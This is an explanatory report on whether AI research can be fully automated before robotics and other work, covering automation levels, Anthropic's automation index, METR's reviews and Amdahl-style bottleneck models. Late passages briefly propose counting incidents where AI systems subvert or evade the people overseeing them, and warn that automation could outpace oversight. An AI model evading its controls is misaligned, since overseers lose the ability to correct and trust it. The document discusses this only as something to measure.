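# Whether AI research can be fully automated before robotics and the wider economy

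## The question, and the terms it needs

Automating AI research means that AI systems take over from people the work of choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models to build better AI systems. By 2026 the leading AI companies were well into this process. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI now writes most of the code inside these companies, which it did not do even a year earlier. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. In April, Google reported a figure of 75% for its new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

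No laboratory, however, reports AI research that runs without people. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. According to the announcement, people still decide what the company works on, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether a system is enlarged, halted or released. After OpenAI published new measurements in November, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quoted the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same measurements, reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although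 one pretraining specialist said an AI agent had suggested important ones.

Could the remaining human work disappear from AI research while robots are still limited and most of the economy has barely adopted AI? The answer depends on what AI can do and on how we define "automated", since people in this debate use the word for several different things.

### Three end points

A body of work is fully automated when AI does every task in it without human labour. We can ask when this will be true of AI research, of all computer-based work, or of all work. AI research is by far the smallest of the three, with thousands of researchers employed at the frontier companies. Computer-based work includes everything people do through a screen, such as bookkeeping, drafting contracts, answering customers and most engineering design. All work also includes physical jobs such as nursing, plumbing, farming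 and building data centres, so automating it requires capable robots as well as capable software.

Part of the order follows from logic. AI research is done almost entirely at computers, so computer-based work can't be fully automated until AI research is, and work as a whole can't be fully automated until computer-based work is. The open questions are how much time will separate these milestones and how much other work will have been automated when AI research is fully automated. By then AI might have taken over most office work, in which case the remaining gap could be short. Or it might have taken over very little, with a decade or more to go before machines can wire a house.

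It is unclear whether AI research includes collecting data from the physical world. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, raises the possibility that enough data on human perception could train robots to do all physical labour, and points out that AI researchers cannot automate the collection of such data. A laboratory might therefore have no human researchers and still depend on people to record the world. Its research would count as "fully" automated only if that recording is a purchased input, like electricity, rather than a research task. Most participants in the debate treat it as an input.

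### Tasks, jobs and supervision

Suppose a researcher at a large laboratory has the idea that a language model might learn more efficiently if its training data came in a different order. She codes the idea, runs it on a small model, reads the result, and decides whether to try it on a larger model, change it, or drop it. Each of these steps, including having the idea, is a task, or one unit of work. Her job is all of these tasks plus everything else the laboratory expects of her.

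AI can automate some of a job's tasks without automating the whole job. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Jakub Pachocki said in March 2026 that AI now finishes experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. He would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". A researcher in that position codes much less and spends her time on ideas, results and decisions, perhaps for several experiments at once. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how far automation has gone. A company where AI writes 80% of the code has automated most of one task, but we can't tell from that figure who chose the experiment or who noticed that the result was wrong.

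The five steps are only the common part of her work. Beyond them lies the long tail, the many tasks that are rare, varied or hard to specify. A run stops halfway with an error that nobody has seen before. A result looks splendid because some of the test questions had slipped into the training data. Another team wants the same chips in the same week. In Hyperdimensional's account, a researcher with a new direction in mind may spend months refining the thesis, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to allocate computing power to it, and the essay rates this kind of bargaining as much harder to automate than coding. No single item of this sort fills much of her year. But full automation requires AI to handle all of them, or the laboratory to rearrange its work so that they stop arising. (A research group made up of AI systems might have less need to win over colleagues. It would still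 have to divide up the chips.)

Research can be automatable without being automated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. If an AI system matched our researcher in every task but cost ten times her salary, her job would not be automatable in this sense. Research is automated only when AI actually does it, and regulation or slow adoption can keep people employed in work that AI could do.

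A company's own choice can also hold automation back. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that by June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Pachocki were writing of a "significant fraction" of research done by AI "in tandem" with people, and of a lasting human role in "deciding what is worth doing". The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. If OpenAI had come to doubt that AI could do the whole job, then the job is further from being automatable than the company once thought. If it simply prefers to keep people in charge, the job may still become automatable on the original schedule, with automation held back by a policy that competitors need not share.

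Most of what people now do around AI-written code is supervision, which means instructing AI systems and checking, correcting and approving their output. At Google, human developers review the code that AI generates. Some of this work is new. Our researcher used to check her code as she wrote it, but now she reads code she did not write and must decide how closely to read it. Supervision is human labour, so research that people supervise is not fully automated, however little they do. The research institute Epoch AI follows this rule in its scale of automation levels, reserving the top grade for work with no human in the loop. AI might take over supervision too, with one system checking another, but somebody has to be willing to rely on the result.

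### Why the order matters

If AI research is automated first, each improved system could start work on its successor almost at once, because new software needs no factory. AI might then improve very quickly while shops, hospitals and building sites carry on much as before. Few outsiders would see it happen. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research without anyone outside knowing. Hyperdimensional adds that most people already cannot keep track of the current pace of improvement, and may not notice a faster one.

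Economic statistics would give little warning that AI progress was accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that help produce goods and services. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into research, so in their model algorithms can improve faster and faster while economic output does not accelerate at all. They concede that this clean division is a simplification, and that progress in easily checked work would probably spill over into other coding and much of mathematics.

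This sequence is dangerous because some activities would speed up more than others. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. If AI research speeds up but factories and clinics don't, the vaccine will arrive late.

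Now suppose that AI research and most other work are automated at about the same time, because an AI system able to do our researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs. Companies would then be using such systems, or slightly weaker ones, in accounts departments and call centres while people were still doing part of the research. The effects would be visible in output, hiring and wages before research was fully automated, so governments would have public evidence to debate.

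How someone interprets the same evidence therefore depends on the order in which they expect automation to happen. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Someone who expects everything to be automated at about the same time can take this as a sign that fully automated research is still some way off. Someone who expects research to be automated first learns little from it, because they would have predicted little change in the wider economy anyway.

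Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best and have most reason to automate. They expect AI to do much more of it within a few years, and ask readers to take seriously even the possibility of full automation in that time.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in 2025. They think a research job requires such a wide range of abilities that an AI that could do all of it could already do most other work, so broad automation should come first or at about the same time.

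Others doubt that the human share will reach zero, at least soon. In one version of this view, Altman and Pachocki's "tandem", AI does much of the research and people still choose its aims. In another, the work includes a long tail of tasks, and a few that are hard to automate could hold up all the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues write more about how fast AI research will speed up than about who will do it. They consider a self-sustaining acceleration of narrow capabilities more likely in the near term than one of broad capabilities. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback from better AI to faster research is still too weak to sustain either, though it seems to be strengthening.

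### Good's argument and "recursive self-improvement"

The British statistician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in a 1965 article about the "ultraintelligent machine", a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that certainty. They argue that the explosion may not happen if good ideas grow harder to find, or if the machines run short of something they cannot produce by thinking.

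Good's premise also settles the order of automation, though he doesn't discuss it. His machine is better than people at everything intellectual from the start, so AI research and all other desk work become automatable at the same moment. Anyone who argues that AI research will be automated first has to assume a weaker machine, one that excels at AI research but may be mediocre at contract law, and explain why it would be so much better at one than the other.

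The process is now usually called "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised in the 2000s and may have coined. People use the term in conflicting ways, which two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted in a note of July 2026. Everyone agrees that it refers to feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

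RSI is already under way in the loosest of these senses, but no laboratory claims to have reached it in Favaro and Clark's sense. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. Press reports of a post that Pachocki published in September 2026 gave the term different meanings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* explained RSI as AI systems improving themselves "without human intervention". Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* explained it as AI systems increasingly helping to improve the systems that follow them. A reader of the first report would conclude that OpenAI's chief scientist expected human researchers to become unnecessary before long, while a reader of the second would conclude only that he expected researchers' tools to get better.

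Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason. They ask instead whether AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This differs from asking whether research is fully automated. In their model, people can keep contributing as long as their number does not grow, so progress could begin to accelerate by itself while our researcher still had her job. Progress could also slow down after a laboratory replaced all its researchers, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI systems' ability to find them.

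## What AI researchers do, and how much of it AI does now

Any estimate of how much of an AI researcher's job AI already does depends on a list of the tasks in that job. Economists who study automation in the United States usually take their task lists from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that occupation's 15 tasks, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI researcher does, from choosing a research direction to fixing a typo in her code.

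Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it in June from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

### Six stages of research

The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle, which the glossary site Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Our researcher goes through all six with her idea about the order of training data. She decides that this idea is more worth testing than her others. She designs the experiment by choosing the orders to compare, the model size and the result that would count as an improvement. She builds it by writing the code and preparing the data, runs it, analyses the results, and writes a memo for her colleagues.

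Each category covers more than these few steps suggest. The Run category, for example, has three parts. The first is monitoring, in which people watch training and evaluation runs, catch problems as they emerge and fix runs that falter. The second is keeping large clusters of chips working and fully used. The third is keeping the service that customers use stable, which few people would consider research, although the same companies must do it.

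Epoch AI split a task into parts when AI seemed likely to take them over at very different times. It divided work that requires "taste" especially finely, such as deciding whether to try a promising training recipe on a larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can make such judgements. It considered arranging the list by stage of training but decided against it because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would have appeared under every stage and others under none.

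A list like this describes how people do research, and AI systems may not need to do it the same way. In Epoch AI's example, if AI systems can share results with one another without memos, nobody has to automate memo-writing. A laboratory could therefore employ no researchers while some of the sixty tasks remained unautomated. New tasks that no human researcher ever had could also appear, and Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways so unlike today's research that the list would not cover them at all.

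### Six levels of automation

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, defines "automation" broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. Under that definition, a chatbot that saves our researcher ten minutes counts as automation. Epoch AI's scale separates such help from work that AI does by itself. The examples in the table are illustrative, and all concern one task from the Run category, dealing with a training run that has begun to go wrong.

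| Level | Epoch AI's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | An engineer watches the charts, finds the fault and repairs it without AI. |
| AL1 | Marginal | She asks a chatbot what an error message means and does the rest herself. |
| AL2 | Assists | AI searches the logs and suggests causes. She tests them, makes the repair and checks everything. |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI runs the tests and writes the repair, but she chooses each step and puts the pieces together. |
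| AL4 | Leads | She asks AI to get the run working again. It finds the cause and tests a repair, and she approves it. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run. Nobody asks for the repair or approves it. |

At AL3, the engineer still decides what happens next. At AL4, the AI makes those decisions within a task, but the engineer chooses the task and is responsible for the outcome. At AL5, she is no longer involved.

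Epoch AI defines the top level of the scale as "little or no" human involvement, while Anthropic's version allows none. Only Anthropic's definition corresponds to full automation, because supervision counts as human labour.

Denain, Kwon and Ho, who work outside the AI laboratories, call their estimated ratings "quite subjective" and invited AI researchers to correct them. They also suggested that companies could classify their own records of AI use by task. Anthropic did something similar three months later.

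### What AI does at each stage

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) is the most detailed company account of which tasks AI can handle. It is a self-report, and most of its internal figures have not been checked by outsiders. Overall, it reports that Claude, the company's AI model, matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. Of the six categories, AI is furthest along in Build and Run and least far along in Decide.

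One of Anthropic's tests shows how much AI has improved at the engineering part of research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean real training runs would speed up as much. The test also suits AI unusually well, because the goal is set in advance and success is measured by timing the code.

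In Anthropic's example from running experiments, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. This example looks like AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, since the engineer handed over the problem and Claude found the method.

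Claude does not always manage this. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

Claude can also design experiments when people have set the question. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the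 scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

That leaves people with the start and the end of the cycle. According to Anthropic, they are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. These judgments take far less time than writing code once did, but every other task depends on them.

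### Anthropic's automation index

Examples cannot show how much of the whole job AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work to produce the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to update it regularly.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic built its list of tasks. The company extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted these into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how each type of task was being done and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. The list is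 several times finer than Epoch AI's and is based on the work staff did.

By August, Claude led 26% of the AI research work at Anthropic, meaning that it operated at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that none had reached AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under a person's close direction.

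Anthropic also sets a demanding standard for AL5. As Mint describes it, the AI system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Claude's repair of the crashing jobs doesn't meet the first requirement, because an engineer noticed the problem and pointed Claude at it.

METR, an outside group, has since examined Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that, based on what it was told, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In a response carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly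 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Both statements fit an index with much work at AL3 and AL4 and none at AL5. They support it less than they seem to, because METR's account of how AI helps came partly from the same company's employees. Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying the details would show other companies how to go faster.

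METR was less reassured than Anthropic about the models in use in mid-July, when Anthropic collected its sample of tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

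### Why a share of code is not a share of the job

Laboratories published figures for AI-written code before they had anything like the index. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. In May 2026, Claude's share was over 80%.

Anthropic's figure of over 80% counts lines accepted into its production code, while Google's 75% refers to new code, so comparing them can't show which company is further ahead. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers its figure of over 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than people.

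The two figures also don't measure how much work people have given up. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026, which would be 800 lines. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 would still be more than she merged before. People surely typed far fewer than 160, given how Anthropic counts, but the example shows that AI's share of code can rise from almost nothing to 80% without people writing any less.

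Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody was doing. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one at Anthropic would have spent that long on it, so the fixes raised Claude's share of the code without taking over anyone's task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort, so even a 90% share might not double an engineer's productivity.

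Counting lines also cannot distinguish AL3 from AL4. An engineer who dictates each function to Claude and one who gives it a vague complaint can both report that AI wrote all their code, though the first works at AL3 and the second at AL4. This helps explain why Anthropic could report that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code in May but led only 26% of its research in August.

### How far the index can be trusted

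The index avoids these problems by rating tasks instead of counting lines, but one Claude model investigated the tasks and another graded them. If Claude tends to overlook the small corrections that people make, both models may miss them and rate AL3 work as AL4. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The error could also understate Claude's role, and a constant bias would have little effect on the trend. People or another company's model could roughly estimate the error by regrading a few hundred tasks blind.

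The sample may be skewed because its tasks come from written records. An afternoon of debugging leaves a long trail of messages and files, while a lunch conversation in which two people agree to abandon a project may leave one line or nothing. If people still do a larger share of the unrecorded work than of the recorded work, which seems likely, the sample makes research look more automated than it is.

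The set of tasks also changes as a laboratory reorganises around AI. Suppose our researcher used to clean her data by hand, and an AI agent now does it as a minor step in a larger assignment. Data cleaning may soon disappear from the records. A list based on later records would then omit it, so the index would understate how much of her old job has gone. The 800 fixes have the opposite effect, because they add AI-led work that no person had been doing. Anthropic's list describes the company's work in July 2026, and the further a reading is from that month, the less certain it is that the list still describes the job.

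The measured share of AI-led work can also depend heavily on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a job has ten common tasks that take up 95% of the hours and ninety rare ones that take up the other 5%, and AI leads all the common tasks but none of the rare ones. An index weighted by time would put AI-led work at 95%, while an index that counted each type of task once would put it at 10%. Both figures are correct, but the time-weighted one better reflects how a researcher spends her week. It also gives little weight to the rare tasks, which AI would have to take over before the job was fully automated.

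These weaknesses matter most when people use the index to predict full automation. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If we take the February reading as 1%, a straight line through February and August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026.

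Both curves, however, describe work at AL4. Anthropic's reading for AL5 is zero, which gives no trend to extrapolate. The index could reach 100% with every task in the company at AL4 and still supervised. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when AI chooses the steps towards a goal that a person has set. To reach AL5, AI must also find the goal, and the company must accept the result without anyone approving it. Success at choosing steps is only indirect evidence that AI will soon be able to find goals, and the decision to stop approving results depends on how much the company trusts the system and how serious a mistake would be.

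Todd's extrapolation may still be right. Favaro and Clark point out that AI systems once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, then became good at both, and they suggest that research judgement might improve in the same way. If it does, the last level could come soon after AL4. The index won't show whether this is true until some work reaches AL5.

### What better measures would look like

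*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that most existing data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real work AI does. It proposes that companies and outside bodies track measures such as how researchers spend their time, how research budgets divide between capital and labour, and how often AI systems subvert the people in charge of them.

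Records of researchers' time would fill the largest gap in Anthropic's index. Suppose AI-led work rises from 26% to 80% and our researcher's hours of coding fall to nothing. If she now spends those hours reading AI-written code, her job has changed but her work is still needed. If her total hours also fall, with no loss of output, AI is replacing her. Time records would distinguish these cases, even though the automation level of each task looks the same in both. They would also show which rare tasks kept interrupting her, which can't be seen in a percentage of all work.

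The capital share is the part of research spending that goes on things like chips and electricity instead of pay. It should rise as AI replaces people, and would reach 100% in a laboratory with no human labour. Accountants could calculate it without relying on an AI system's judgement. But the share also depends on things other than automation. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff already has a capital share of 90%, and that share would rise if the company bought more chips for experiments that people designed. It would fall if competitors bid up the salaries of star researchers, even while AI took over more of their work. The measure is therefore more useful alongside headcounts and time records than alone.

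Counting subversion incidents addresses a different risk, that automation could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Two laboratories might both report 26% AI-led work, but the AI systems in one might repeatedly evade their controls. That laboratory has less reason to remove its human supervisors, however capable its systems are. A low count is harder to interpret because incidents may be rare or may be going undetected.

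OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, proposes measuring the models' progress instead of the human share of the work. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it wasn't trained on. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, so lower is better. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) has risen from about 37% to more than 45%.

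If companies published such scores regularly, outsiders could see whether progress in this part of training was speeding up, but not whether AI researchers, human researchers or larger computers were responsible. For that, they would also need comparable data from each company on who does the work. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for collecting such data. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, partly so that they can monitor measures such as the index. Until other laboratories use the same task list, weights and graders, the difference between a score of 26% at one company and 40% at another could be due entirely to how each company counts.

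## How the tasks left to people limit the speed-up

We cannot infer how much faster AI research goes from the share of it that is automated. If AI takes over nine-tenths of a laboratory's work, the pace might rise tenfold, a hundredfold or hardly at all, depending on how much the remaining tenth delays the rest.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for choosing the idea and interpreting the results. If AI does the 80 hours of work instantly, she still needs 20 hours, so she can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Better AI coding can't raise that number, because it doesn't shorten the 20 hours.

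This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel. Let *f* be the fraction of the original time spent on work that AI takes over, and let *k* be the factor by which AI does that work faster. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*, so:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

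As *k* grows without limit, *f*/*k* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which is 5 when *f* is 0.8. The speed-up is already 3.6 when AI codes ten times as fast as a person, and it rises only to 4.8 when AI codes a hundred times as fast. Once *k* is 10, our researcher gains more from handing over another tenth of her work, which raises the speed-up to 5.3, than from making the coding instantaneous, which raises it to 5.

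Anthropic reports this effect in its own organisation. Code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and staff working with AI now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### When plentiful work can make up for scarce work

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but research is more flexible. If experiments take almost no time or money, our researcher can try twenty versions of a mediocre idea instead of waiting for a good one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. When *s* is 0, no amount of experimenting makes up for a missing idea. When *s* is between 0 and 1, extra experiments help, but the shortage of ideas still limits total research output.

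The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a large number of equally weighted tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. If *y* is the output on each task, the rate of progress *Y* is proportional to:

[∫ *y*^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (*s* − 1)/*s*

The integral adds up *y*^θ over all the tasks, and θ is negative whenever *s* is below 1. The ceiling on the speed-up follows in four steps:

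1. Before automation, people spread their time evenly. Set output on each task to 1, so that *Y* is also 1.
2. AI takes over a fraction *f* of the tasks and produces unlimited output on them. Because θ is negative, *y*^θ falls to zero for these tasks and they drop out of the sum.
3. The same people now share out the remaining 1 − *f* of the tasks, so output on each rises to 1/(1 − *f*).
4. The rate of progress becomes [(1 − *f*) × (1/(1 − *f*))^θ]^(1/θ), which simplifies to (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − *s*)).

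With *s* at 0, this is Amdahl's 1/(1 − *f*). A moderate amount of flexibility raises the ceiling a great deal:

| Share of tasks automated (*f*) | Ceiling at *s* = 0 | Ceiling at *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A small example makes the second column easier to believe. At *s* = 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If nine of ten tasks are automated and everyone moves to the tenth, output on that task rises from 1 to 10. Output on the automated tasks is effectively unlimited, so their reciprocals are zero. The tenth task has a reciprocal of 1/10, so the mean is 10 ÷ (1/10), or 100. One factor of ten comes from people changing tasks, and the other comes from the abundant output of the automated tasks, which makes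 each unit of scarce human work more productive.

Both columns assume that people can change tasks freely. If everyone kept their current tasks, the ceilings at *s* = 0.5 would fall to 5, 10 and 100, and at *s* = 0 there would be no speed-up. Real laboratories lie between these two cases. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years making chips run efficiently may be a poor judge of which research direction to back.

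Unlimited AI output is a less demanding assumption than it sounds, at least in terms of the number of workers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. But producing more AI output on the same tasks brings diminishing returns. In Jones's model, making AI 1% more productive at the tasks it already does raises the pace of research by 1% times the machine share of research spending. That share shrinks as AI improves at a fixed set of tasks but rises when AI takes over new ones, which makes it an awkward measure of automation.

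The result is extremely sensitive to *s*. With 80% of tasks automated, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 25 to almost ten million, and at *s* = 1 there is no ceiling. No laboratory would get near that figure, because it would first run short of other things, above all computing power. Jones treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure separately for each field of research.

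The formula also leaves out changes in the remaining work. The ceiling doubles if AI helps people do their remaining tasks twice as fast, and falls if people must spend time supervising the automated tasks. The formula also weights all tasks equally, so *f* overstates automation if AI has taken over many trivial tasks and few important ones.

### Why the last few percent count for so much

At *s* = 0, each halving of the human share of the work doubles the ceiling on the pace of research, so going from 98% to 99% automated raises the ceiling by the same factor as going from nothing to 50%. A laboratory that automated one percentage point of its work every month, with AI doing its part instantly, would take 50 months to double its original pace and 90 months to reach ten times that pace, but only nine more months to reach 100 times.

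After four years, someone watching this laboratory might wrongly conclude that automation does little to speed up research, just before it begins to do a lot. It would also be a mistake to wait for full automation before worrying, because research is already a hundred times faster when people still do 1% of the work.

METR accused Anthropic of overlooking that second possibility. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that AI could dramatically accelerate progress without fully automating research. It gave the example of a laboratory where AI does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the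 results, while people decide only the overall direction. If setting the direction had taken 5% of the original work, research could go at most 20 times as fast as before, even at *s* = 0.

METR also found the evidence thin. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question, in METR's view, was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five people at first gave a less sceptical answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.

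METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its objection about partial automation did not depend on how capable Opus 4.6 was, and it applies more strongly to later models.

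### What the measured speed-ups measure

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the pace had doubled. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that could be attributed to AI.

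Other measures suggest much larger effects. The table includes results from METR's (2026) survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, conducted between February and April.

| What was compared | Whose work | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Typical engineer at Anthropic | About 8 |
| Self-reported output with AI against output without it, March 2026 | 130 research staff at Anthropic | About 4 |
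| Self-reported speed with AI against speed without it | 349 technical workers surveyed by METR | 3 |
| Self-reported value of work with AI against value without it | The same 349 workers | 1.4 to 2 |
| Pace of AI development with AI's help against the pace without it | Anthropic as a whole, September 2026 | No sustained doubling |

The survey figures are medians. The value estimate is a range because METR asked about value in three ways. The factors mostly get smaller as the measures move from the amount of code towards progress in AI.

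Anthropic itself says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its June essay also gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another. Code now takes so little effort to produce that its volume is a poor measure of productivity. According to Anthropic, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, but it is hard to believe that the world was producing fourteen times as much useful software.

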